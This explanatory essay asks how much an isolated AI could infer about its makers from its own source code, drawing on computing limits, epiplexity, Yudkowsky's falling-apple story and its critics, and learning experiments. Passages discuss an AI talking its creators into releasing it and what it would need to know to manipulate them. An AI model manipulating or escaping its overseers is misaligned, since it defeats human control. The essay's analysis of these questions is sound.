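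Given the right laws of physics and unlimited computing power, a superintelligence could search a simulation for every species that ever writes its exact source code. If it found a million of them and they all slept, it should conclude that its makers sleep. If half of them grieved for their dead, and it had no reason to weigh some more heavily than others, it should put the chance that its makers grieve at 50 percent. This method could be very powerful because few species would ever write that particular file, down to the spelling of every name in it. It is the best argument I can think of that a little data contains a lot of hidden knowledge, but the search would take far too much computing to be practical.

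### What it costs to try everything

There are 2^n possibilities that are n bits long, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a billion billion possibilities per second would get through every 60-bit possibility in about a second. Trying every 90-bit possibility would take it about 40 years, and trying every 120-bit possibility would take about 42 billion years, three times the age of the universe.

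The physicist Seth Lloyd has estimated how much computing the universe itself could have done. Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics. A physical system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. The energy of the matter in the visible universe is roughly its density ρ times c^2 (c is the speed of light) times a volume of (ct)^3, where t is the age of the universe. Multiplying the rate by t, and ignoring small factors, gives:

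operations ≈ ρ × c^5 × t^4 / ħ ≈ 10^120

The matter would have had about 10^90 bits of memory. By Lloyd's deliberately generous estimate, all the computers people had ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10^31 operations.

A computer made of the entire visible universe could have performed about 10^120 operations, or about 2^399. At one operation per possibility, it could have tried every possibility up to about 400 bits long, which is 50 characters of plain text or roughly one line of a program. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, so a quantum computer could at best raise the limit to about 800 bits, or two lines.

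Lloyd's figures are also a minimum for simulating the visible universe on a quantum computer. An AI that searched a simulated universe for the file would therefore need at least as much computing as the real universe could have done since the big bang, even if it already had the right laws. If it had to try every 500-bit set of laws, it would have about 10^150 universes to simulate.

More computing power wouldn't remove the need for evidence. With enough of it, an AI could list all 2^100 possible sets of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about its makers, but it couldn't tell from the list which set was true.

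### Cleverer search needs structure

A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10 billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 100 tries, but if the dials are silent, the thief may need all 10 billion, regardless of intelligence.

Methods that beat exhaustive search rely on partial answers that show whether they are on the right track, or on tests that each rule out a huge number of candidates. The determinant of a 30-by-30 matrix is a sum of about 2.7 × 10^32 products, but the standard shortcut needs only about 9,000 multiplications. The permanent of a matrix that size has less structure to exploit, and the best known methods take on the order of a billion steps.

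It is hard to be sure that a problem has no hidden structure. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer gets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must determine whether any setting of the variables meets them all. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2^n steps. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false with an algorithm whose exponent grows like n × log log n / √(log n), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of n (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gave another refutation.

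The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

For many other problems, nobody has found a good shortcut. One example, from Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether a fast method exists is a form of the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Large quantum speedups also depend on structure in the problem. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports an AI proof that rules out very large quantum speedups for working out yes-or-no properties of random bits.

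An isolated AI can use its source code as evidence about individual traits of its makers. For example, round numbers in the code are less surprising if the makers count in tens, whatever else is true of them. The AI can therefore give that hypothesis more weight before it has any view about the makers' feelings, and build up its account piece by piece instead of testing one complete description of a species after another. The code provides no such evidence about a trait that left no mark on it, directly or through other traits.

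### What a reasoner with limited time can learn

Kolmogorov complexity and Shannon's measures ignore the cost of computing. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity that takes it into account. Choose a time limit, and consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within that limit. Then find the program P with the smallest total of:

|P| + average of log2(1/P(X))

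The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the winning program, the first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that a reasoner with that much time could learn from the data. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a reasoner.

A long run of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an endlessly repeated "01" has little of either. Finzi and colleagues group configuration files full of randomly generated keys with random data, while the inner workings of an algorithm are rich in structure. An AI studying its own archive would presumably learn more from some files than from others of the same length.

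A reasoner's time limit can greatly affect how random a string looks to it. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. A reasoner with unlimited time would find only as much randomness in the string as there was in the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output looks almost completely random to a reasoner whose time grows only as a power of the string's length, and that such a reasoner can learn almost nothing from it.

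Computing can also produce structure that is worth learning. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A reasoner with unlimited time could predict the grid by running the rules, but one with less time does better to learn which objects form and how they move and collide. This knowledge can take more bits to write down than the rules. In this sense, the isolated AI could create a great deal of useful information by thinking. For instance, it might work out how simulated creatures compete or when cooperation benefits them.

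However, epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, whatever its subject. Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee success on any particular task. For example, a million bits of structure about objects in the Game of Life may include nothing that helps explain grief.

The amount left to learn also depends on what the reasoner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a program that simulates financial crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices can learn a lot from them, but if it also gets the simulator's code, there may be very little structure left to learn. The simulator's code generates the prices, whereas the isolated AI's code is a product of the people it is trying to understand, so the AI has to reason backwards from it. Backward problems can be much harder than forward ones. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering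 them from the product is so difficult that much of cryptography has relied on it.

### Can a system improve its predictions by changing itself?

Some critics think that thinking alone would achieve much less than this. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues against Bostrom's scenario of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI makes itself smarter at an accelerating rate. Bostrom's model says that:

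rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a smarter system puts in proportionally more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that if recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no intelligence explosion.

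Benthall then applies this to prediction, using Bayes' rule as the model. A predictor can calculate more accurately until it applies the rule perfectly, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. A better prior would also help, but in Benthall's view the predictor has no intelligent way to give itself one, because the prior is whatever it believed before the data came in. Better data would help too, with no obvious upper limit, but the predictor has to get them from its environment. The isolated AI can't, so on this model it can improve only the accuracy and speed of its calculations.

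Those improvements could still be huge, because the limit may be far away. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without learning any new rule of chess, and in Benthall's terms nearly all of that improvement was better calculation. The point about priors also fits an ideal reasoner better than a real one. A real reasoner has not thought of every hypothesis, a problem Turing worried about in codebreaking, and it can improve by thinking of a new one.

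Benthall calls the argument "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, and an AI with an internet connection could collect more data. The argument is more persuasive about the isolated AI, which cannot collect any.

### Does superintelligence without knowledge make sense?

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, questions the thought experiment, arguing that a superintelligence with no knowledge at all is mathematically impossible. On this view, intelligence consists mostly of stored abstractions, such as the multiplication table that a child memorises and later uses to multiply larger numbers. A system has to build these step by step, and it could skip steps only if it already knew which ones to skip.

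Even if the system started with the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some hypotheses over others, that bias would itself be knowledge and would have to come from somewhere. The essay illustrates this with an extreme case in which someone fills a neural network with random numbers and, by extraordinary luck, gets exactly the weights of a fully trained network. The network would have learned nothing, so all its abilities would count as inductive bias, but it would contain the same knowledge as the trained one.

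That seems right, but it rules out less than it may appear to. An isolated AI can be ignorant of people and still have logic, mathematics and perhaps long practice in artificial worlds. AlphaZero built its abstractions about chess from the rules and a general learning method. Even if learning must be slow, as the essay concludes, that is no great obstacle to an AI with as much time as it needs.

The essay's warning about computing time also needs a qualification, because a problem can sometimes be solved without checking every possible answer. Its example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. A map contains everything needed for the answer, but the essay says that a couple of hundred cities would take more work than fits into the lifetime of the universe. That is true of trying every route, since 200 cities allow about 10^372 of them.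 But in 2006 a team of mathematicians found a provably shortest route through 85,900 points, using methods that could rule out vast numbers of routes at once.

Some abstractions learned from one subject seem to help with another. The essay mentions that GPT-2, an early language model, can recognise images reasonably well with little modification. But GPT-2 still needed training on images. By the same reasoning, practice in artificial worlds might reduce, but not eliminate, the evidence an AI needs about people.

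### Does a mind need a body?

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that a closed system could never develop superhuman intelligence, because intelligence depends on a rich, constant exchange with the outside world through senses and actions. Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a "global brain", a network of people, computers and other technologies.

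Heylighen's objection, if taken as a claim about all intelligence, is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero, which had no body and needed only a simulated board. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are less clear evidence against him, because the systems that found them had learned from mathematicians with bodies and arguably belong to the kind of network he describes. Part of the objection also does not apply to the thought experiment, in which the superintelligence already exists and the only question is what it could infer.

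Heylighen's point is stronger when applied to people. Much of human psychology concerns bodies that get hungry, tired, ill and old. An AI could simulate a creature whose body stores limited energy and watch how it behaves when the energy runs low. This might give it a fair idea of what hunger does, even if it never felt hungry. But somebody has to choose how that body works, and the AI could just as easily simulate a creature that feeds on sunlight and never needs to rest. The isolated AI would have to infer from the file which kind of body humans have, whereas a person learns this by living in one and meeting others.

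## The falling apple: how much physics three video frames contain

The best-known claim about inferring a lot from very little is about video, though the isolated AI has only a file to work from. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. If it could get that from three frames, it might be able to infer a lot about the people who wrote its code from a megabyte of it.

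### The message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars start to change, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after a month and a half, leaving 4,194,304 bits (half a megabyte), which fit naturally into a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows with 32 bits in each cell.

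After years of work, two theories remain: the grid is either a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or the starting position of a cellular automaton like the Game of Life. Any clever theory can be made to fit data its inventor has already seen, so researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test their models on the other 224.

A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits rule out the cellular automata. The objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly. The third grid shows how their motion is changing, which forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expected.

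People start guessing about the senders' minds only after millennia of further grids, when they make out creatures with tentacles that seem to be teaching them the word "rock". The lessons are so slow that people conclude the senders can't be very bright. Evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved, decide that they probably reproduce asexually, and begin to plan how to talk them into letting humanity out of what is evidently a simulation. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for its makers.

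So even in the story, the psychology comes from pictures of the senders, lessons by them, and later conversation. The isolated AI gets none of this. Commenters also pointed out that the story's humans start with thousands of years of science. One argued that a mind like Einstein's needs rich experience just to work, and would go mad if it were uploaded to a fast computer and shown one frame every decade.

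Yudkowsky addresses the mathematical part of this head start by arguing that people who had never seen a solid object projected onto a flat surface would still have invented the geometry of projections. That seems right, and the isolated AI could invent it too. But the evolutionary psychologists in the story learned their subject from life on Earth, and geometry couldn't replace that knowledge.

### What Yudkowsky claims about the apple

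The claim about the apple is more careful than most retellings. It is that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though Newton's mechanics might still be the dominant one. The AI might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

Yudkowsky accepts the usual limits on what anyone can deduce from finite data. On average, one more bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Repeated data adds no information, and a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has "correlation exactly zero" across the worlds the observer considers possible.

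He complains that people who hear there is a limit assume it must be modest. A supernova's power is limited too, he remarks, but a fireproof suit won't protect anyone from it. He means the limit set by Solomonoff induction, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to it.

### What each frame adds

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a detailed rebuttal. In it, titotal interprets Yudkowsky as claiming more than he wrote. On this reading, three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. While allowing that Yudkowsky might only have meant that the AI would come up with the equations, titotal objects that a monkey at a typewriter could do that without deducing anything.

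Suppose the AI has already worked out how the file encodes a picture, which may be hard in itself. The first frame rules out a vast number of possible worlds, though infinitely many remain. If the apple has turned a little by the second frame, marks near its centre have moved further than marks near its edge. Some have disappeared round one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. titotal thinks the AI could guess from this that it is looking at a solid three-dimensional object. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* questions whether the AI could get even that far, because the guess depends on knowing how light behaves.

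With the third frame, the AI can see that the apple is speeding up. If a webcam takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame, it drops about 5 millimetres by the second and another 16 by the third. But three positions give only one measurement of acceleration, so the AI needs a fourth frame to check whether the acceleration is constant. It also doesn't know how large an apple is or how long a frame lasts, so it can only express the acceleration in pixels per frame per frame.

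After that, new frames soon stop helping. titotal asks what frame 21 reveals that the first 20 did not. Higher resolution doesn't always help either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on is hardly more useful than one from a toy camera. In Yudkowsky's own story, too, the physicists are learning almost nothing new by the fifth grid.

### Why the apples do not seem to attract each other

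According to Newton, any two masses attract each other. A video of two falling apples ought therefore to show them drifting together, but it shows them falling side by side. The reason is that the attraction is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms whose centres are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10^−11) × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

acceleration = force / mass ≈ 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second per second

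The acceleration in titotal's post is less than a tenth of this, apparently because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass. Alone in empty space, the apples would take about 30 hours to meet, not the five days in the post. The correction doesn't affect the argument. Between the first frame and the third, each apple moves towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom, while both fall 22 millimetres.

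A gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, billions of times stronger than the gravitational attraction between two apples. The AI probably couldn't average out the wind over a huge number of videos, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, and this may pull them together in every video. To measure gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, the physicist Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup that videos of everyday scenes wouldn't include.

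Taken at face value, the video is evidence against Newton's law. To keep the law, the AI has to suppose that an unseen body is pulling both apples down, one about 10^25 times as heavy as an apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. titotal writes that Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, "is not kind to such a theory". That seems too strong. Solomonoff's version of the razor penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and writing 10^25 takes only a few more bits than writing 10. A commenter also thought it quite natural to suppose that the world continues beyond the picture. But nothing in the video favours the unseen planet over other explanations, which is the real problem with it.

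### Other reasons for an apple to fall

Many other explanations are possible. The ground might exert the same pull on everything, or objects might speed up until something stops them. Perhaps the apple has a hidden property like electric charge. Even if masses attract, the force might depend on the cube of the distance, or not on distance at all. To find out, the AI would have to compare the force at different distances, but over a fall of 22 millimetres the Earth's pull changes by only about 7 parts in a billion.

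The camera might also be on an accelerating spaceship. This explanation slightly complicates titotal's argument, because Einstein started from much the same idea. Someone in a closed, accelerating box sees dropped objects fall just as they would on a planet, and Einstein built general relativity on that resemblance. An AI that thought of the spaceship might therefore be partway to the theory. But Einstein also knew that light and heavy objects fall at the same rate, which a video of one apple can't show.

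The shape of the blade of grass depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade with twice the weight and twice the stiffness would bend in exactly the same way. The stiffness comes from the plant's internal structure, which a webcam can't record. Colour doesn't help much either. An ordinary camera records only three numbers for each point, and many different spectra would produce the same three, which undercuts some commenters' hope that the AI could recover the spectrum of the light and get from there to quantum physics.

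At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the two sample pictures, of an apple and of some grass, were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Any AI that confidently deduced general relativity from how those objects fell or bent would have been fooled. It should also consider that it might be in a simulation, where the physics could be whatever the programmers found convenient.

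One commenter answered that even a fake apple is evidence about the real world, because somebody had to want a picture of an apple and have a machine that could draw one. The AI could therefore ask which laws of physics allow creatures who make such pictures. Like Bostrom's point about the peptide database, this is correct in principle, but in practice the AI would again have to do the impossibly long search through whole universes.

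### Is general relativity the simpler theory?

Newton's theory and Einstein's make almost the same predictions for a falling apple. Near the Earth's surface, the relativistic corrections are on the order of one part in a billion. Astronomers had to look much further away to tell the theories apart. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate.) Light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers needed a solar eclipse to photograph the effect.

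The likelihood ratio between the two theories after three frames is therefore practically 1, so the AI's odds on general relativity against Newton shouldn't change. titotal concludes that the AI would have no reason to consider general relativity at all, since simpler physics explains everything it has seen. A commenter objected that this takes Newton's theory as the default. The frames favour neither theory, and a mind that had spent ages on the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations just as simple.

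titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write, and that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, only a constant downward force. But as the commenter pointed out, a law that is easy to state may be very hard to compute, and Solomonoff's prior rewards only the short statement. In the end titotal granted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and motion. An AI with three pictures knows none of that. The commenter, for his part, declined to defend the claim about three frames.

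He also suggested that an AI that had already thought of quantum field theory would find general relativity much more natural than Newton's theory. Quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, describes forces using fields and classifies each field by the mass and spin of its particles. The particle of light, for example, has no mass and a spin of 1. The idea is that if gravity's particle has no mass and a spin of 2, Einstein's equations more or less follow.

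*Historical and Philosophical Insights about General Relativity and Space-time from Particle Physics* (Pitts, 2019) recounts how physicists worked this argument out in detail. In 1939 Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli found that Einstein's equations for weak gravity in empty space are the equations of a massless spin-2 field. The field must respond to some source to have any effect, and the equations are consistent only if that source is conserved. The only reasonable candidate is the total energy and momentum of everything, including gravity itself. Gravity must therefore act on itself, which requires a correction to the equations, then a correction to the correction, and so on. These corrections add up to general relativity.

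This result may not be inevitable. *Beyond the Cosmological Standard Model* (2014) calls Einstein's gravity "the unique low-energy theory" of an interacting particle of this kind. But *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) notes that a well-known derivation by the physicist Stanley Deser proves only that the procedure can lead to general relativity, not that it must, and that the question of uniqueness "does not seem to be fully closed".

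The argument also needs premises that three frames of an apple can't supply. According to Pitts, physicists assumed special relativity and a stable world, and they relied on the observed bending of light, which rules out simpler theories with a spin-0 particle. They also had to decide whether gravity's particle has exactly zero mass. A tiny mass would give a family of rival theories, which looked hopeless in the 1970s but have become respectable again since 2010.

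Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds up fairly well if it only concerns which theories the AI would think of. A mind that good at mathematics could easily have general relativity on its list by the third frame, or even before the first. But as titotal has shown, the frames would give it almost no reason to believe the theory. Similarly, the isolated AI could have human psychology on a very long list of possibilities and still know nothing about its makers.

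### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

Yudkowsky still thinks people underestimate how far thinking can replace data, but he has recently argued this with better examples. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an online supplement that answers common questions. In one answer, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they accept that even a civilisation of brilliant, very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. But they argue that it would wait less often than one might expect, because a good enough thinker may notice that old observations already contain the answer.

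Their example is again Einstein, who impresses them because he found relativity from "so little data". But that data included Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had been measuring for generations. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another answer in the supplement, imagines an AI that has read nothing written after 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars in the astronomer Tycho Brahe's notebooks. To do this well, the AI would have to discover how planets move, which Brahe never did (though, according to a note, language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics).

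Brahe's records are a much stronger case than the apple. They cover many orbits of Mars, whose distance from the Sun changes enough that the Sun's pull on it varies by about 45 percent. The records contain the evidence for an inverse-square law, and Johannes Kepler and Newton eventually extracted it. Neither answer mentions the three frames.

### A falling rock and the people filming it

Shortly after *That Alien Message* appeared, a commenter named Nick doubted that an AI could learn human psychology from footage of a falling rock, however much information the footage held. Nick's objection was "uncorrelation". A rock falls the same way whoever films it, so the video seemed equally likely to come from any number of alien species.

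Another commenter wasn't sure that the correlation was "literally zero". An AI that had worked out the laws of physics would know something about the processes that must underlie its makers' thoughts, and might form rough first hypotheses about their psychology. But the commenter agreed that it would need more direct data, such as answers to its questions, before it knew enough to manipulate anyone.

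This is probably right, but a real correlation can be of very little use. Suppose half of all intelligent species grieve for their dead, and 55 percent of species on planets with Earth's gravity do. An AI that measured the gravity perfectly would gain 0.29 bits of evidence that its makers grieve.

A commenter named Marcello thought the video would reveal much more. An AI might learn the strength of gravity, the density of the air, what the rock and the light source were made of, and how the camera worked. It might also work out that the makers see by light rather than sonar, and which colours they see. Marcello wrote that all this would reveal a lot about our psychology. Others replied that a webcam is too crude for some of these measurements, and that the AI would have to know chemistry before it could identify a rock by its appearance.

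The most promising items on Marcello's list come from the camera rather than the rock. Cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor, and a species with four would probably have built a different camera. The camera resembles source code in that its makers designed it to suit themselves.

Nick accepted that such facts would narrow the possibilities somewhat, but thought they would still "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies". Oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision on a planet of known size could still have a wide range of psychologies, unless evolution tends to produce similar minds in similar conditions. Nick thought the chance of that was not negligible.

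## Experiments on replacing data with computing

Researchers have measured how much real learning systems gain from extra computing, which thought experiments about apples and rocks can't show. They gave the systems a fixed amount of data and let them work on it for much longer than usual. They have also tested whether systems that predict their data well discover the laws behind it.

### Getting more out of the same text

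A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good such a model could get if text were scarce and computing unlimited. They note that the computing used for training grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent.

The experiments limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text, roughly 150 million words, and scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The best loss from the standard method was 3.75. A model would get about the same loss if it always narrowed the next token to 43 candidates, including the right one, and gave each an equal probability.

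The standard way to use more computing is to train a larger model and go through the same text more times. Both help at first, but eventually the model starts to fit the quirks of its training text, and its predictions about other text get worse. For example, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling every weight towards zero during training, so that a weight stays large only if the text keeps supporting it. For their largest models, the best setting was more than 30 times the usual one. Larger models were then consistently better, and the loss followed a simple curve, where N is the number of weights in billions:

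loss ≈ 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

A bigger model shrinks the first term but not the second, so the loss levels off at 3.43 however large the model gets. Averaging the predictions of several models, each trained separately from a different random start, lowers the loss further. With an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, the loss would level off at an estimated 3.17, which is as uncertain as choosing at random among about 24 tokens.

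The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, a factor extrapolated to infinite computing. The best combination actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text.

More text would help far more than more computing. When Kim and colleagues extended their curves to unlimited text, the loss levelled off at about 1.9, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly seven equally likely tokens. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that unlimited computing would take a model trained on 200 million tokens only about a third of the way from the standard method's best result to what unlimited text would allow.

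The paper also reports a much larger factor, 17.5, but from a different kind of experiment. The researchers gave further training on mathematics to Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already trained on a huge amount of text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly better together than one copy trained in the ordinary way on 73 billion. Some of the gain came from better training settings.

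In one of their experiments, a model with 300 million weights generated new text, and a second model of the same size, trained on a mixture of this text and the original, made better predictions than the first. This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the second model also had the original text, and the first had not extracted everything from it. An isolated AI might likewise understand its file better if it reread it alongside its own notes, although the file would contain no more information than before.

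### Rewriting the text with an outside model

In a follow-up, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used computing to produce new versions of the scarce text. They had a language model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents, again about 200 million tokens in total, up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. They then trained a small model on the originals and the rewrites together.

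The rewrites were worth 1.48 times as much original text, and the gain had almost stopped growing by the 32nd version. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the factor to 1.64. The best method, with a factor of 1.80, was to insert explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next. It also showed less sign of levelling off. (These factors can't be compared directly with 5.17, because the models they improve on already had the stronger weight decay.)

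The model that wrote the new versions, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had been trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 75,000 times as much text as the experiment was supposed to allow, so its explanations could include facts that were not in the documents. An isolated AI would have to write its explanations without this outside knowledge. Kim and colleagues expect that a model trained only on the scarce data could also produce useful rewrites if it had enough data and computing, but training a good enough one was too expensive for them to try.

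### Why a child needs so few words

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, fewer than Kim and colleagues gave their models. A leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many as the child has heard. In 2026, a LessWrong post citing these figures started a debate about what they mean, with replies from several people including the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes.

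The post's main explanation for the gap is that people bring a lot of knowledge to whatever they learn. A teenager may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after nearly two decades of learning how objects move and how other people behave. Evolution also built some expectations into the brain before that.

As evidence, the post describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players normally finished the game in under two minutes, helped by prior assumptions like ladders being for climbing and keys opening doors. When the disguises hid the main visual cues to what each object was, players took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Most of the disguises had little effect on a learning program that the researchers tested on a smaller, related game, since the program had started without those assumptions.

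Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with all the training of a self-driving car, but he thinks the brain has a much better learning method. He argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive as well as a human in 30 hours. The post's more optimistic estimate was a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving.

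They also disagree about what counts as data. The post suggests that a child's senses may supply as much data as a leading language model gets. Byrnes replies that vision probably supplies more than 99 percent of this, yet people born blind are generally just as intelligent as sighted people. This is a good reason to doubt that the amount of sensory data explains the gap. But blind children still grow up among people who talk to them and respond to what they do, and the isolated AI lacks that kind of data.

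If the brain does have a much better learning method, a superintelligence might have one too, and could then learn about people from far less evidence than today's systems need. But children also have the advantage of being people themselves, which no learning method could provide.

### A network that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Even with plenty of data, a system can predict very well and still miss the law behind what it predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares imagined an AI using Tycho Brahe's notebooks to discover how planets move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried something similar with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

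The researchers generated 10 million sequences of positions, each following the planets of one imaginary solar system, for a total of about 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

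Kepler could also predict orbits well, using ellipses, without knowing about gravity. To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct answers. If the network already used something like Newton's law to predict positions, those few examples should have been enough for it to work out the other forces. But its answers were poor, even for our own solar system.

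The researchers then repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁ × m₂ / r², where r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five did not include distance.

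When Vafa and colleagues gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law for every sample, so a lack of evidence was not the problem. The original network had found some other way to predict positions. Its predictions were already almost perfect, so more training of the same kind would have had little left to correct.

A similar result appeared with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to continue a game with legal moves often made mistakes when reconstructing the board, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had often learned only enough about the board to predict legal moves. An isolated AI could likewise become good at predicting the next line of its own code without forming a correct idea of who wrote it.

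### Building in the right assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit experiment's failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the network had no indication that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001. It never learned the layout of space accurately, so it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

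Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead. This let small errors build up when a network based one prediction on another, and the planets in its predictions often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors. They then predicted orbits well, but in Kepler's way, by fitting an ellipse to the positions they had seen and continuing along it.

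To get Newton's approach, the researchers let a network see only the last two positions instead of 100. For a short time step Δt, the laws of motion give approximately:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so to predict how the orbit bends, the network has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the pull of gravity at the planet's current position.

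The change worked. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Liu and colleagues could calculate the force from the network's internal activity with an accuracy of about 0.999 when the network saw two positions and about 0.9 when it saw 100. Their accuracy for the size and shape of the ellipse was 0.9 with two positions and about 0.998 with 100.

This is impressive, but the researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. If they had gone by accuracy alone, they would have chosen more, since networks given more positions made better long-range predictions. The network also did not output a law, and the researchers had to know about force to look for it inside the network.

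The task was also easier than the original because every sun in the simulation had the same gravitational strength, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. With suns of different strengths, the network would have needed at least three positions instead of two to infer how strongly a particular sun was pulling.

An earlier system by Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. In these experiments, near-perfect prediction was not enough, and a system recovered the law only when people who knew the answer supplied the right assumptions. The isolated AI would have to choose its own assumptions about its makers and would have no established theory to compare them with.

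### Language models from before 1931

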